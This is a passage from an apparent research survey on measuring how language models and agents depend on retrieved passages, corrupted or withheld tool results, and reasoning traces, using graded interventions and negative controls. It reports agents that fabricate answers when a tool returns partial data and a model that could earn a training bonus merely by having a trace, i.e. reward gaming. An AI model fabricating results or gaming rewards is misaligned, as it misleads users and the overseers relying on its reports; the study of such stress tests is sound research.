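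Jeripity Venkata used one false answer per question and did not vary how far it was from the truth. The high rates show that these models often accept a plausible error, but they don't show whether the models would also accept an implausible one, such as an olanzapine dose of 300 mg.

### The number of passages as a dose

An experimenter can also vary how many passages the model sees. Wu and colleagues compared one document with five, choosing the four extra documents for their similarity to the question. These are the percentages of answers that matched the original document:

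| Model and document | One document | Five documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, document wrong and own answer right | 58 | 38 |
| GPT-4o, document right and own answer wrong | 90 | 87 |
| Claude Opus, document wrong and own answer right | 29 | 24 |
| Claude Opus, document right and own answer wrong | 90 | 78 |

The extra documents made Claude Opus less likely to use the original document, especially when the original was right, as one would expect if the extra documents were mainly a distraction. GPT-4o became much less likely to adopt wrong answers but only slightly less likely to adopt right ones. Some of the extra documents may have supported the right answer.

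Abbas and colleagues increased the number of passages from one to ten and found no significant change in how often Qwen models answered from memory. They had replaced the original value with a false one in every passage that contained it, so extra passages could not support the right answer. This may explain why their result differs from the result for GPT-4o.

"Number of passages" thus combines three doses: how many passages support an answer, how many contradict it and how many are irrelevant. An experimenter could hold the total at five and vary the number of wrong passages from zero to five, which would keep the context length roughly constant. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* lists the difference between one wrong passage in five and four in five as a question for future work.

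### When retrieval spoils a right answer

Retrieved text can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, measured this with eleven models and 1,186 chemistry questions that require up to four facts. The models could search a fixed collection of texts up to five times (unlike agents that search the live web, where results can change between runs). Their measure is:

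Suppression rate = (questions right without retrieval but wrong with it) / (questions right without retrieval)

The average was 6.7%, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. Retrieval still helped overall. Mistral Large lost about 54 right answers but gained about 560, which raised its accuracy from 32% to 75%.

The suppression rate probably includes some lucky guesses that the model would not have repeated anyway. Asking every question twice without retrieval would show how many.

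*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* tested Qwen2.5-7B on simple factual questions that the model had answered correctly without passages. The model kept 94% of its right answers when given correct passages, but only 28.5% when given wrong passages on other questions of the same kind. The 6% loss with correct passages gives an idea of how much chance contributes, so most of the loss with wrong passages must be due to their false content.

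Chance may explain much more of the loss when the passages are irrelevant. On a pharmacists' exam, irrelevant passages lowered the same model's accuracy only from 64.5% to 62.2%, but the model lost right answers on 10.5% of all questions and gained them on 8.3%. If the passages contained nothing useful, the gains must have come from chance, and many of the losses probably did too. The suppression rate would be 16%, although accuracy fell by only about two points.

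## Withholding and corrupting tool results

In most retrieval experiments, the experimenter decides what the model reads. An agent, which is a language model that calls tools in a loop, partly determines what it reads. After each result, it either makes another call or answers. If an experimenter alters the first result, the agent may make a different second call and get a different second result. Epidemiologists call this a time-varying treatment. For example, a doctor may set each month's drug dose using a blood test that last month's dose affected.

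Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, deleted one search result at a time from an agent's work on 1,000 questions and reran the agent from that point. They scored the effect on the final answer, the next query and the number of turns, and compared it with how much the same passage helped a model that saw only the passage and the question. Across 23,322 cases, the two measures were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.026). About 36% of the passages helped the agent's search but were no help alone. In one example from the paper, the agent was asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It first found a passage that named Linda Lingle as the governor but didn't mention her party, then found the party by putting her name in its next query. Some of the measured effects may be chance, since removing any passage can send an agent down a different path.

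### Frozen logs and live reruns

An experimenter can alter one result and keep the rest of the log frozen, which estimates the result's direct effect, or let the agent continue live from that point, which estimates its total effect. The same distinction applies to frozen and regenerated continuations of a trace. Deleting the Lingle passage from a frozen log would probably change nothing, because the later passage about her party would still be there. In a live rerun, the agent might never find that later passage.

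Frozen logs are easier to control. *CITECHOICE* (2026) studies which documents a search agent cites. The researchers rebuilt each conversation with live search turned off and changed one thing, such as the order of two documents. Before each of the 452 trials, a program confirmed that nothing else had changed.

Tools can also change things outside the conversation. If a wrong result leads an agent to delete a file, correcting the log does not restore the file. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that editing the log and continuing from there estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of what the agent has read, given the files as they now are. To estimate the total effect, the experimenter has to restart from before the wrong result.

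A restart may not reproduce the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. Final scores were the same throughout, so checking only the scores would have missed the problem. (A fixed script chose the actions, so the test doesn't show how much such differences affect a language model.)

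Live reruns also need a comparison group that restarts in the same way. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a placebo in which the experimenter replays the agent's original action and lets the agent continue afresh five times. The experimenter then subtracts the success rate of these runs from the success rate with a replacement action. This corrects for the effect of restarting and the agent's chance of recovering without help.

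Scoring a live rerun against the original log can be misleading, so it is safer to score the final outcome. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared models working from correct earlier calls with the same models working from their own. By the sixth call, earlier mistakes had reduced the models' ability to make the correct call by about 70%. But the scoring required an exact match with a fixed sequence. After a mistake, the correct later values depended on numbers the model never saw, so it could not return to the sequence however well it reasoned.

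### Which doses researchers have varied

| Dose | Levels tested |
|---|---|
| Share of calls withheld | Usually none or all, with one sweep that withheld the calls a classifier rated least useful |
| Share of results corrupted | Four levels, from 25% to 100% |
| Size of the error in a result | Two broad bands |
| Turn at which the fault enters | Three search steps, with different questions at each |

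Researchers have properly swept only the share of tool results that are corrupted. When they withhold results, they usually withhold all or none. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an agent that handled 1,500 past alarms by following written procedures. It was about 98% accurate with its tools and 97% accurate without them. Its training had included examples without tools, so it could do the same work itself. This is a clear case of bypass, but because the test removed the tools entirely, it doesn't show what happens when a tool fails halfway through a task.

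How a tool fails also affects how agents respond. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents made up an answer in up to 38% of runs when a tool returned partial data, but mostly reported the failure when the tool refused outright. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a corrupted value. These faults differ in kind, not amount, so an experimenter who increases the number of withheld calls should withhold them all in the same way.

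The turn at which to intervene is hard to vary because many agents make few tool calls. *When Tools Lie* (2026) tested mathematical agents, and 213 of its 221 corruptions fell on the first call. Plausible false results reduced Claude Haiku's accuracy from 100% to 72% and Claude Sonnet's from 100% to 81%. Each model had fewer than 30 corrupted trials, so the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

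### How often agents adopt corrupted results

The broadest test so far comes from Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, who corrupted the results of three tools used by 14 models. The adoption rate is how often the false content appeared in the final answer, among runs in which the agent had received it. The override rate is the same figure for questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool. These are the averages, in percent:

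| Tool and task | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (factual questions) | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Second language model (document summaries) | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor (arithmetic) | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The override rate is better evidence of reliance than the adoption rate, especially for search. Many of the false search answers had once been true, such as Olaf Scholz being German chancellor. A model with outdated knowledge might have given that answer without searching, and it would still count toward the adoption rate.

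Less plausible answers had less effect. Adoption in search was 37% for invented names and absurd numbers, and 13% for answers taken from unrelated questions, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor. Adoption fell similarly in ClashEval.

Yang and colleagues corrupted the code executor's output by multiplying or dividing every number in it by a fixed factor, and they reversed the sign in half of the problems. Adoption was 35.5% for errors of 1–100% and 24.5% for errors of 101–10,000%. Among the smaller errors, it was 56.3% when the sign was right and 14.7% when it was reversed, so the sign made more difference than the error range. Reversing the sign also makes the "size" of an error ambiguous. Changing 50 to −51 counts as a 2% error with a reversed sign, although the new value is 101 away from the true one.

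The executor results may also partly reflect models following the prompt's instruction to use the tool. When six of the models received the same wrong numbers from the user instead, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The tools and instructions also differed in that test, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole drop.

Models often flagged the problem but used the wrong number anyway. When two Qwen models gave the executor's wrong answer, 88–96% of their traces mentioned a conflict and 64–73% contained the correct value. Nearly every model also made more calls when the executor was corrupted. But the factor stayed the same throughout a problem, so running the same code again returned the same wrong number and seemed to confirm it.

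### Agents that can check the source

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) had agents answer questions about small data tables. The experimenters altered what a tool returned but never the tables, so agents could reliably check the result by reading the rows. For example, the tool might report that Store A had the highest revenue, $450,000, when the table gave that figure for Store B.

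Corrupting tool results lowered the success rates of three agent frameworks running a GPT model by 26 to 39 percentage points across 118 tasks. These figures include runs in which the agent never called the affected tool and so never received the false result. Agents received the false result in 74% of runs in smolagents and 86% in LangGraph and AutoGen.

This is the problem of non-compliance in a drug trial, where some patients never take their pills. Comparing everyone assigned to each group keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the effect. Looking only at those who took the drug can introduce bias, because they chose to take it. If assignment matters only when the corruption arrives, dividing each drop by its delivery rate gives the average effect on runs that received it:

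| Framework | Drop in success (points) | Share of runs reached | Estimated drop when reached (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 39 | 74% | 53 |
| LangGraph | 32 | 86% | 37 |
| AutoGen | 26 | 86% | 30 |

The same problem affects comparisons of adoption rates. Yang and colleagues' false answers reached Claude Sonnet 5 on 60% of 90 search questions and Grok 4.6 on all 90. The models' adoption rates, 59% and 49%, therefore describe different sets of questions.

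Tao and Yin also tested whether telling an agent to verify its answer helps. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and only the first result corrupted, success was 89% after one attempt, 100% when the agent tried again from scratch, and 90% when it was given its first answer and told to check it. The automatic scorer may have underrated the checked answers. On a separate set of 20 tasks, it gave them only 80%, but people judged them as good as the answers from the plain retry.

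A plain retry succeeded because the second attempt could read correct data. In a smaller experiment with three public tables, Tao and Yin controlled what data the second attempt received. With correct data, agents succeeded in all 48 retries and in 47 of 48 reviews of their earlier work. With corrupted data, retries and reviews each failed all 48 times.

They then corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible results in 1,572 runs that each included a second attempt. In 101 of these runs, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. But in 78 of the 101, every relevant check returned corrupted data. Only one of the other 23 runs included a check in which the scorer could find the correct answer. Most of these agents never received good evidence, so it would be wrong to conclude that they ignored it.

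### Asking for an answer before and after a call

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, used a cheaper method, the forced answer. Just before and just after each tool call, they told the model to choose an option based on everything it had seen so far and to reply with a single letter. The agent, built on Qwen3-VL-30B, answered questions about images and could call tools to read text, find objects or estimate depth. Across 15,782 calls:

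| Forced answer before and after the call | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 11.8% |
| Right, then wrong | 9.9% |

In a sample of these calls, 309 had a wrong tool result and a right earlier answer. The wrong result overturned the right answer in 43 of those calls (14%). This estimate is rough because another model judged which results were wrong, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the cases.

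A more direct contradiction had a much larger effect. When a detector falsely reported that an object in the image was absent, the model's probability that the object was visible fell to 14%, compared with 99% after a correct report. Telling the model to distrust such contradictions raised that probability only to 46%.

A tool call can be useful even if the forced answer stays the same. The passage naming Linda Lingle would probably have left the forced answer unchanged, because the model still didn't know her party. A call can also change the model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. Before-and-after comparisons also don't show what would have happened without the call, because the extra text alone may change some answers. Adding an irrelevant tool result would show how often this happens.

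Liu and colleagues also withheld calls during live runs. They trained a classifier to predict which calls would turn a wrong answer into a right one, and replaced the rest with a message that the call had been skipped. In a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, this cut calls from 1.34 to 0.20 per question, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. When they varied the classifier's cut-off for Qwen3-VL-30B, stricter cut-offs withheld more calls, but accuracy was highest at a moderate one. The classifier withheld the least promising calls first, so withholding calls at random would probably do more harm.

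### Finding where a fault entered

If an agent gives a wrong answer after several searches, can an investigator tell which search went wrong? Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested this by planting a fault at a known step and letting the agent continue live. In one experiment they replaced a single fact in otherwise relevant passages, which gave three outcomes:

| Step of the fault | Runs | Gives the planted fact | Answers correctly | Gives another wrong answer |
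|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 | 10% | 71% | 19% |
| 2 | 168 | 12% | 70% | 18% |
| 3 | 48 | 17% | 27% | 56% |

The recovery rate is much lower for later faults, but this may be because the questions differ between rows. Only the first two rows include questions from HotpotQA, an easier dataset. In another experiment, which used only the harder dataset, MuSiQue, and more visible faults such as empty search results, recovery was 82%, 84% and 82% at the three steps. Planting a fault at each step of the same questions would settle whether the questions explain the decline.

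For the runs that ended in a wrong answer, Pothuru and colleagues compared ways of finding the planted fault. A judge, which was another language model, read the log. The other two methods repaired one step at a time, starting with the earliest, and blamed the first step whose repair led to the right answer. All three had access to the correct answer. These are the percentages of faults they located, for the replaced facts:

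| Method | Fault at step 1 (91 runs) | Fault at step 2 (51 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the log | 43 | 49 |
| Repair a step and keep the later ones | 88 | 59 |
| Repair a step and rerun the later ones | 92 | 14 |

Rerunning the later steps probably does badly when the fault is at step 2 because the method repairs step 1 first. Step 1 had no fault, but the method then reruns step 2 with correct passages, which removes the planted fault. The answer comes out right, so the method wrongly identifies step 1 as the source. In one case, the fault replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at step 2 of a question about a country's president. Repairing a step while keeping the later steps unchanged correctly identified step 2, but rerunning the later steps identified step 1, and the judge chose step 3.

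The placebo in *ReplayRCA* would help here. If rerunning from step 1 without repairing anything also restores the answer, the recovery can't be attributed to the repair. Keeping the later steps avoids this error, but if a fault at step 1 led to a bad query at step 2, repairing step 1 alone may not restore the answer, and the fault could be missed. The judge located 57% of faults at step 3, but this can't be compared fairly with the repair methods, which were allowed only two attempts and never reached step 3.

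### A graded test for a calculator agent

Experiments with broken calculators go back at least to *Tools Fail* (2024), where models tended to copy the wrong outputs and invent justifications for them. The errors included inserted digits, such as 205 for 25. A graded version would give an agent the same problems but make directed edits of several sizes to the calculator's outputs.

Suppose a shop buys 47.3 kg of saffron substitute at $86.20 per kg and pays $500 for delivery. The agent uses the calculator for the multiplication:

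| Condition | Calculator returns | Total if the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4077.26 | $4,577.26 |
| Reformatted, no error | 4077.2600 | $4,577.26 |
| 1% error | 4118.0326 | $4,618.03 |
| 10% error | 4484.9860 | $4,984.99 |
| 100% error | 8154.5200 | $8,654.52 |

The reformatted result has four decimal places, like the false ones, so comparing it with the unchanged result shows whether the agent reacts to the format. The experimenter should also make half of the false results too low, run each problem several times, and test the agent without a calculator.

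The agent *rechecks* if it calls the calculator again or redoes the multiplication in writing, whatever it finally answers. It *adopts* the error if it gives the predicted wrong total without rechecking, and *ignores* it if it gives the correct total without rechecking. Adopting and ignoring lead to the same total when there is no error, so the two conditions without an error measure only rechecking. An agent that never calls the calculator needs a separate category, since it never receives the dose. *ToolFailBench* (2026) similarly separates skipping a tool from ignoring its result.

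Here are five invented patterns. In each, the agent rechecks 5% of unchanged results. The last three columns give the percentages that adopt, recheck and ignore, in that order:

| Pattern | Rechecks when only reformatted | 1% error | 10% error | 100% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 93 / 5 / 2 | 93 / 5 / 2 | 92 / 6 / 2 |
| B | 5 | 90 / 7 / 3 | 55 / 42 / 3 | 8 / 89 / 3 |
| C | 5 | 90 / 6 / 4 | 55 / 6 / 39 | 8 / 6 / 86 |
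| D | 5 | 4 / 5 / 91 | 4 / 5 / 91 | 3 / 6 / 91 |
| E | 60 | 37 / 60 / 3 | 37 / 60 / 3 | 36 / 61 / 3 |

Agent A relies on the calculator and doesn't notice even when the result is doubled. Agent B also relies on it, but seems to have a rough idea of the right answer and rechecks when the result is too far off. An experimenter who tested only the 100% error would see B adopt the wrong result 8% of the time and might conclude that B hardly used the tool.

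Agent C rejects large errors without any visible check. It gives the correct total, so it must be able to do the multiplication internally, but it accepts the calculator's figure when the error is small. Its 4% rate of ignoring the smallest error is the best estimate of how often it bypasses the tool. Agent D ignores the result at every error size, as expected if it bypasses the tool. This reading would be supported if it also got about 91% of the problems right with no calculator. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports that agents sometimes give plausible answers without tool evidence even when nothing is broken, so bypass is not necessarily a response to the error.

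Agent E rechecks often, but it rechecks just as often when the calculator is right, because it is reacting to the extra decimal places. Without the reformatted condition, its rechecking would look like error detection.

To test whether an agent uses the result of a recheck, the experimenter could corrupt only the first call in half of the runs and every call in the rest. If the agent returns to the correct total of $4,577.26 in the first group but gives the wrong total in the second, it is using the evidence it gets. If it gives the wrong total in both, it has kept the false figure even when the recheck returned the correct one.

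The pattern may also change with the difficulty of the arithmetic. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models adopted 20.5% of wrong results with the correct sign for addition and 64.4% for multiplication. An agent could therefore look like D on additions and like A on long multiplications, and an average over both would not describe its behavior on either.

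## Control conditions that separate use from damage

In the calculator example, agent E rechecked results because they had extra decimal places, and only the control with a reformatted result revealed this. Experiments on traces, activations and retrieved text need similar controls, because an altered input can change a model's answer by being unusual, even if the model did not use the missing content.

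### Missing content or strange input

Researchers who study image classifiers had the same problem. To find which pixels a classifier depends on, they blanked out the supposedly important ones and measured how far its accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that accuracy might fall because the classifier lost information or because the altered images were unlike any in its training data.

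They separated these explanations by retraining. They blanked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the features in both the training and the test data, and trained new models at every level. These models had seen blanks in training, so any remaining loss of accuracy should come from missing information. The loss was far smaller than without retraining. On artificial data in which the useless features were blanked first, retrained models lost no accuracy until the blanking reached the useful ones at 75%.

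Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, objected that retraining produces a different model. If a trained model changes its prediction when an experimenter hides some words, hiding the words caused the change. They argue that people misinterpret this result by expecting it to reflect what the model learned from its training data. The model never learned how to treat inputs with hidden words, so its reaction depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers from which its training started.

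Hase and colleagues trained some text classifiers on ordinary examples and others on the same examples plus copies with most of the words hidden. They then hid the words that a random search had identified as most important. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, this lowered the first group's confidence by 56 percentage points and the second group's by 32. Much of the 24-point difference probably arose because text with hidden words was unfamiliar to the first group. But the extra training may also have made the second group better at classifying text from fewer words.

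The method used to hide words also affects a model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues hid the same randomly chosen words from BERT, an early language model, in several ways. On one dataset, accuracy fell by up to 10 points more when they replaced the words with vectors of zeros than when they used a special mask token. The same words were missing in both cases, so missing content can't explain the difference.

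Retraining is rarely practical for large language models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each point on the curve requires training a new model, which has limited the method to small experiments. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), the results also partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the model. Experimenters can instead keep the model fixed and add control conditions.

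Interventions on activations also need controls, even when the network itself produced the replacement values. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave the model DeepSeek V3 systems of equations followed by 100 dots, then replaced the information stored at the dots with information from a similar question. The answer changed in 35% of cases, but it became the other question's answer in only 6%. Many of the other changes may be damage from combining activations from different questions. To measure this damage, an experimenter could take the replacement from a question with a different first equation but the same intermediate value and answer.

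### Negative controls

Epidemiologists use negative controls for a similar purpose, following a framework that Marc Lipsitch and colleagues published in 2010. They repeat an analysis where the suspected cause can't have an effect, so any effect they find must come from a flaw in the method or from chance. For example, if people who get a flu vaccine also die less often in summer, when there is little flu, they were probably healthier to begin with.

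*Negative control outcomes* (2016) describes three kinds of negative control used in laboratory work: leaving out an essential ingredient, inactivating the supposedly active ingredient, and checking for an effect that the proposed mechanism could not produce. Similarly, an experimenter can run a trace through the editing procedure without changing it, delete only steps that the answer doesn't need, or ask an unrelated question after the edited trace.

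These are the main controls for experiments on language models:

| Control | What it holds fixed | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filler in place of the removed steps | The length of the trace | A shorter trace changed the answer |
| Irrelevant but fluent text in place of the removed steps | The length and ordinary appearance of the trace | Strange-looking text changed the answer |
| Paraphrase | The meaning of the steps | Rewriting of any kind changes the answer |
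| Deletion of irrelevant steps | The content that the answer needs | Gaps in the text changed the answer |
| Unrelated task at the same dose | The intervention | The intervention impairs the model in general |
| Check on the intervention | The whole experiment | The answer stayed the same because the edit failed |

Replacing a step with filler or fluent text removes the step's content, so neither replacement is strictly a sham intervention. Paraphrasing a step or deleting an irrelevant one leaves the needed content in place.

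*Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to state in advance the bias they expect and its direction, and to choose a control that the same bias affects. For example, if the real intervention leaves gaps in the middle of a trace, cutting irrelevant text from the end is a poor control because it leaves no such gaps.

### Whether filler does nothing

Lanham and colleagues used filler to test whether traces help simply by giving the model more tokens to compute with. They replaced the trace with dots, increasing the filler in steps of five tokens from zero to the length of the longest of the 100 traces for that question. Accuracy didn't improve on any of the eight tasks, so extra tokens alone didn't explain the benefit of a trace in this model.

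This doesn't prove that the dots did nothing. According to *Negative controls*, a result near zero can come from opposing biases. Here, the extra computation might have helped while the strange text did harm.

Models can learn to use filler tokens for computation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small model to detect whether any three numbers in a list have digits that add up to a multiple of ten in each position. The last three numbers in the list 01, 10, 73, 27 qualify because their first digits add up to 10, as do their second digits. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots between the list and the answer, but failed without them even when trained for five times as many steps.

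The activations at each dot can hold the sum of one pair, so a later layer only has to look for a third number that completes the sum. The model learned to use the dots only when its training data included worked solutions made up of these independent sums, rather than just solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

By 2026, some large models benefited from filler without this kind of training. Brauer and colleagues put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. These are some of their results, in percent correct:

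| Model and task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, adding a number to a known fact | 54 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V3, systems of equations | 31 | 61 |
| Kimi K2, systems of equations | 18 | 36 |
| Qwen3 480B, letters in names | 43 | 47 |

One question in the first task is to add 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Rows of dots, numbers in order and letters in order helped about equally on this task, but accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled sequences. The prompts also included five examples with filler, which would have made the filler more familiar to the model.

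Filler complicates the comparison if the model can use it to compute. If DeepSeek V3 scored 95% on the Mozart-style questions with a written trace, removing the trace would lower its score by 41 points, but replacing it with filler would lower it by only 23. The 41-point drop measures the benefit of the whole trace, and the 23-point drop is a better estimate of what its words contribute beyond a place to compute. Experimenters should therefore compare filler with no trace, on the same model and task, before treating filler as inert.

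Repeated filler may also distort the measurement. In their study of hints, Zaman and Srivastava replaced each trace with a single set of three dots, saying that non-repeated filler gives more reliable results, but they give no figures for the difference. Three dots also can't control for the length of the trace. Varied neutral text as long as the trace would avoid both problems.

### When the control does more than the real intervention

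Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B read group conversations and decide whether to speak or stay silent. They compared its decisions under three conditions:

| Condition | Decisions that differ from the original |
|---|---|
| Full trace | 0%, by definition |
| Trace cut in half | 27.7% |
| Neutral filler of matching length | 40.3% |

The filler changed decisions 12.6 points more often than the cut did. The paper describes in two ways how much of the trace the filler replaced, and the meaning of this gap depends on which is correct. If the filler replaced the whole trace, keeping the first half preserved some decisions, which suggests that the model used what that half contained, as Mendi and Bent interpret the result. But if the filler replaced only the missing half, both conditions contained the same reasoning, and the gap means that filler disrupts the model more than a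 cut does.

Either way, the truncation result alone overstates how much the decision depended on the trace's content. With its reasoning mode off, the model decided to speak almost every time, and nearly all the decisions that changed switched to speaking. Disturbing the trace seems to have pushed the model towards this default.

Mendi and Bent also tried to train the model to rely more on its reasoning by giving it a bonus for correct decisions that would have been different with a truncated trace. After training, the gap between filler and truncation was 6 to 11 points in three runs, no better than the original 12.6. They suggest that the model could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a trace, whatever it contained. A reward that included the filler control might have avoided this.

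### Paraphrases and irrelevant steps

A paraphrase tests whether the answer depends on the exact wording. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the opening sentences of each trace without seeing the question. The original model then wrote the rest. Accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost every task. They didn't reword whole traces because the last sentences usually state the answer, and the model could have copied it.

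A paraphrase can lose content by accident. In one of Lanham and colleagues' traces, the conclusion is that being waves is the only similarity between light and sound, but the paraphrase leaves out that it is the only one. Paraphrasing is also a weak control for deletion because it leaves no gaps. It is a better control for directed edits, which also replace one complete sentence with another.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared several tests of reliance in cases where they knew which explanation should score higher. For example, they told a model that Rihanna is a researcher and asked whether she is a singer. An explanation that calls her a researcher and one that calls her a lawyer both support the answer "no", but only the first matches what the model was told.

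On fact-checking questions, replacing the explanation with filler gave the right explanation a higher score in 82% of pairs for Qwen2.5-7B but only 28% for Gemma-2-9B. Guessing would give 50%. With truncation, the rates were 75% for Qwen and 42% for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that truncated explanations may be nonsensical, so that the score partly measures a model's sensitivity to strange text. Paraphrasing was the most consistent test, beating chance in five of eight comparisons, but its success rates were only 51–61%.

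Deleting irrelevant steps is a closer control for deleting relevant ones, but it is hard to know which steps are irrelevant. Choosing steps whose removal had no effect in an earlier test would understate the damage from deletion, because it selects the deletions that happened to do no harm. It is safer to insert true but useless sentences, such as "A triangle has three corners", into every trace and delete those. The trace with the added sentences is then the baseline for both kinds of deletion.

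Irrelevant text can itself cause errors if the model uses it. In an arithmetic problem, a sentence taken from another trace might supply a wrong number, so the sentence should contain no numbers.

### An unrelated task at the same dose

Pharmacologists testing a painkiller in rats also check whether the rats can still walk, because a drug that impairs movement can look like one that relieves pain. Similarly, researchers can apply the same intervention to a language model on a task that shouldn't depend on the altered content. If adding noise to the activations at a reasoning step spoils a calculation but doesn't affect the answer to an unrelated question, general damage is a less likely explanation for the error.

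The unrelated task has to be as fragile as the main one. Suppose noise gives a model a 5% chance of error at every step. It would answer a one-step question correctly 95% of the time, but it would complete a ten-step calculation only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The 35-point difference would look like a specific effect on the calculation, even though the noise damages every step equally. The unrelated task should therefore have about as many steps as the main one and about the same accuracy at a dose of zero.

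In steering experiments, an experimenter can also use matched random directions as a control. Self-repair can still hide some of the damage, possibly more in one task than in the other.

### Checking that the intervention reached its target

A flat curve may mean that the model ignored the content or that the intervention failed to alter it. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of their inserted mistakes were plausible mistakes. If the other 20% had no effect, a 20-point average change in answers would mean a 25-point change among the edits that worked.

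Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by measuring which explanation the model assigned a higher probability. If an edit has made the model treat Rihanna as a researcher, the explanation that calls her one should be more probable. The edits passed this check in nearly all fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy questions, where the new information often contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. A good test of reliance may therefore have done badly on the analogies because the edits had failed.

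The right check depends on the intervention. After deleting a step and regenerating the rest, an experimenter should look for the deleted content in the new text, since the model may have written it again. After patching an activation, they can check whether a probe in the next layer detects the new value.

### Subtracting the sham curve

Suppose every trace has ten steps that the answer depends on and ten irrelevant sentences that the experimenter added. The real intervention deletes relevant steps, and the sham deletes the same number of irrelevant sentences of similar length. In this invented example, the response is the percentage of answers that match the original:

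| Number deleted | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, relevant steps deleted | 95 | 92 | 84 | 70 | 55 |
| Agreement, irrelevant sentences deleted | 95 | 93 | 87 | 78 | 67 |
| Real drop | 0 | 3 | 11 | 25 | 40 |
| Sham drop | 0 | 2 | 8 | 17 | 28 |
| Real drop minus sham drop | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |

At the highest dose, the real intervention lowers agreement by 40 points, and the sham, which deletes irrelevant sentences, lowers it by 28. Only the 12-point difference is evidence that the model used the content. Without the sham, the estimate would have been 40 points, more than three times as large.

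The corrected figure is also less certain than either curve, because it includes the sampling error of both. With 500 separate questions in each condition, its 95% interval would run from about 6 to 18 points. Using the same questions in both conditions would usually narrow that interval.

### When subtraction misleads

Subtraction assumes that damage and lost content add up. The calculation at the highest dose is

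(95 − 55) − (95 − 67) = 67 − 55 = 12

The baseline of 95 cancels out, which leaves a comparison between two disturbed traces, one with the content and one without. The experimenter wants to know what losing the content would do to an undisturbed trace, and the answer could be very different:

| | Agreement with content (%) | Agreement without content (%) | Effect of losing content (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
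| Disturbed trace, as measured | 67 | 55 | 12 |
| Undisturbed trace, possibility A | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Undisturbed trace, possibility B | 95 | 93 | 2 |

In possibility A, the disturbance often stops the model from using the trace, which leaves less reliance to detect, so the subtraction would understate it. In possibility B, an undisturbed model can work out the missing steps from the question but a disturbed one can't, so the same subtraction would overstate reliance.

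Agreement also has a floor. If a model guessing among four options matches its original answer 25% of the time, and the sham alone lowers agreement to 30%, the real intervention can lower it by only about five points more. A small difference at that dose is weak evidence of whether the model used the content. Lower doses, where the sham has hardly reduced agreement, are more informative.

The share of the drop that remains after subtraction also depends on the scale. In the example, lost content accounts for 12 of the 40 points, or 30%. On the log-odds scale, where agreement is measured as log(p / (1 − p)), it accounts for less than a fifth of the drop.

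An experimenter can get closer to the undisturbed comparison by using resampled traces that leave out the content. If these natural-looking traces change the answer about as often as deletion does, after subtracting the sham rate from the deletion rate, interaction is less of a concern. If they change it much more often, the result may resemble possibility A, unless the resampling introduced other differences.

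## Fitting and reading the curve

After running the real and sham interventions at several doses, an experimenter usually averages the responses over all questions and draws a curve through the averages. This curve can have a different shape from the curve for every individual question.

Suppose an experimenter truncates the traces of 100 questions, each 100 steps long. In one set of questions, every answer changes abruptly but at a different dose: the answer to question 1 changes when one step is missing, the answer to question 2 when two are missing, and so on. In another set, the probability of the original answer falls gradually for every question. Both sets have the same average curve:

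| Share of steps removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement, both sets (%) | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
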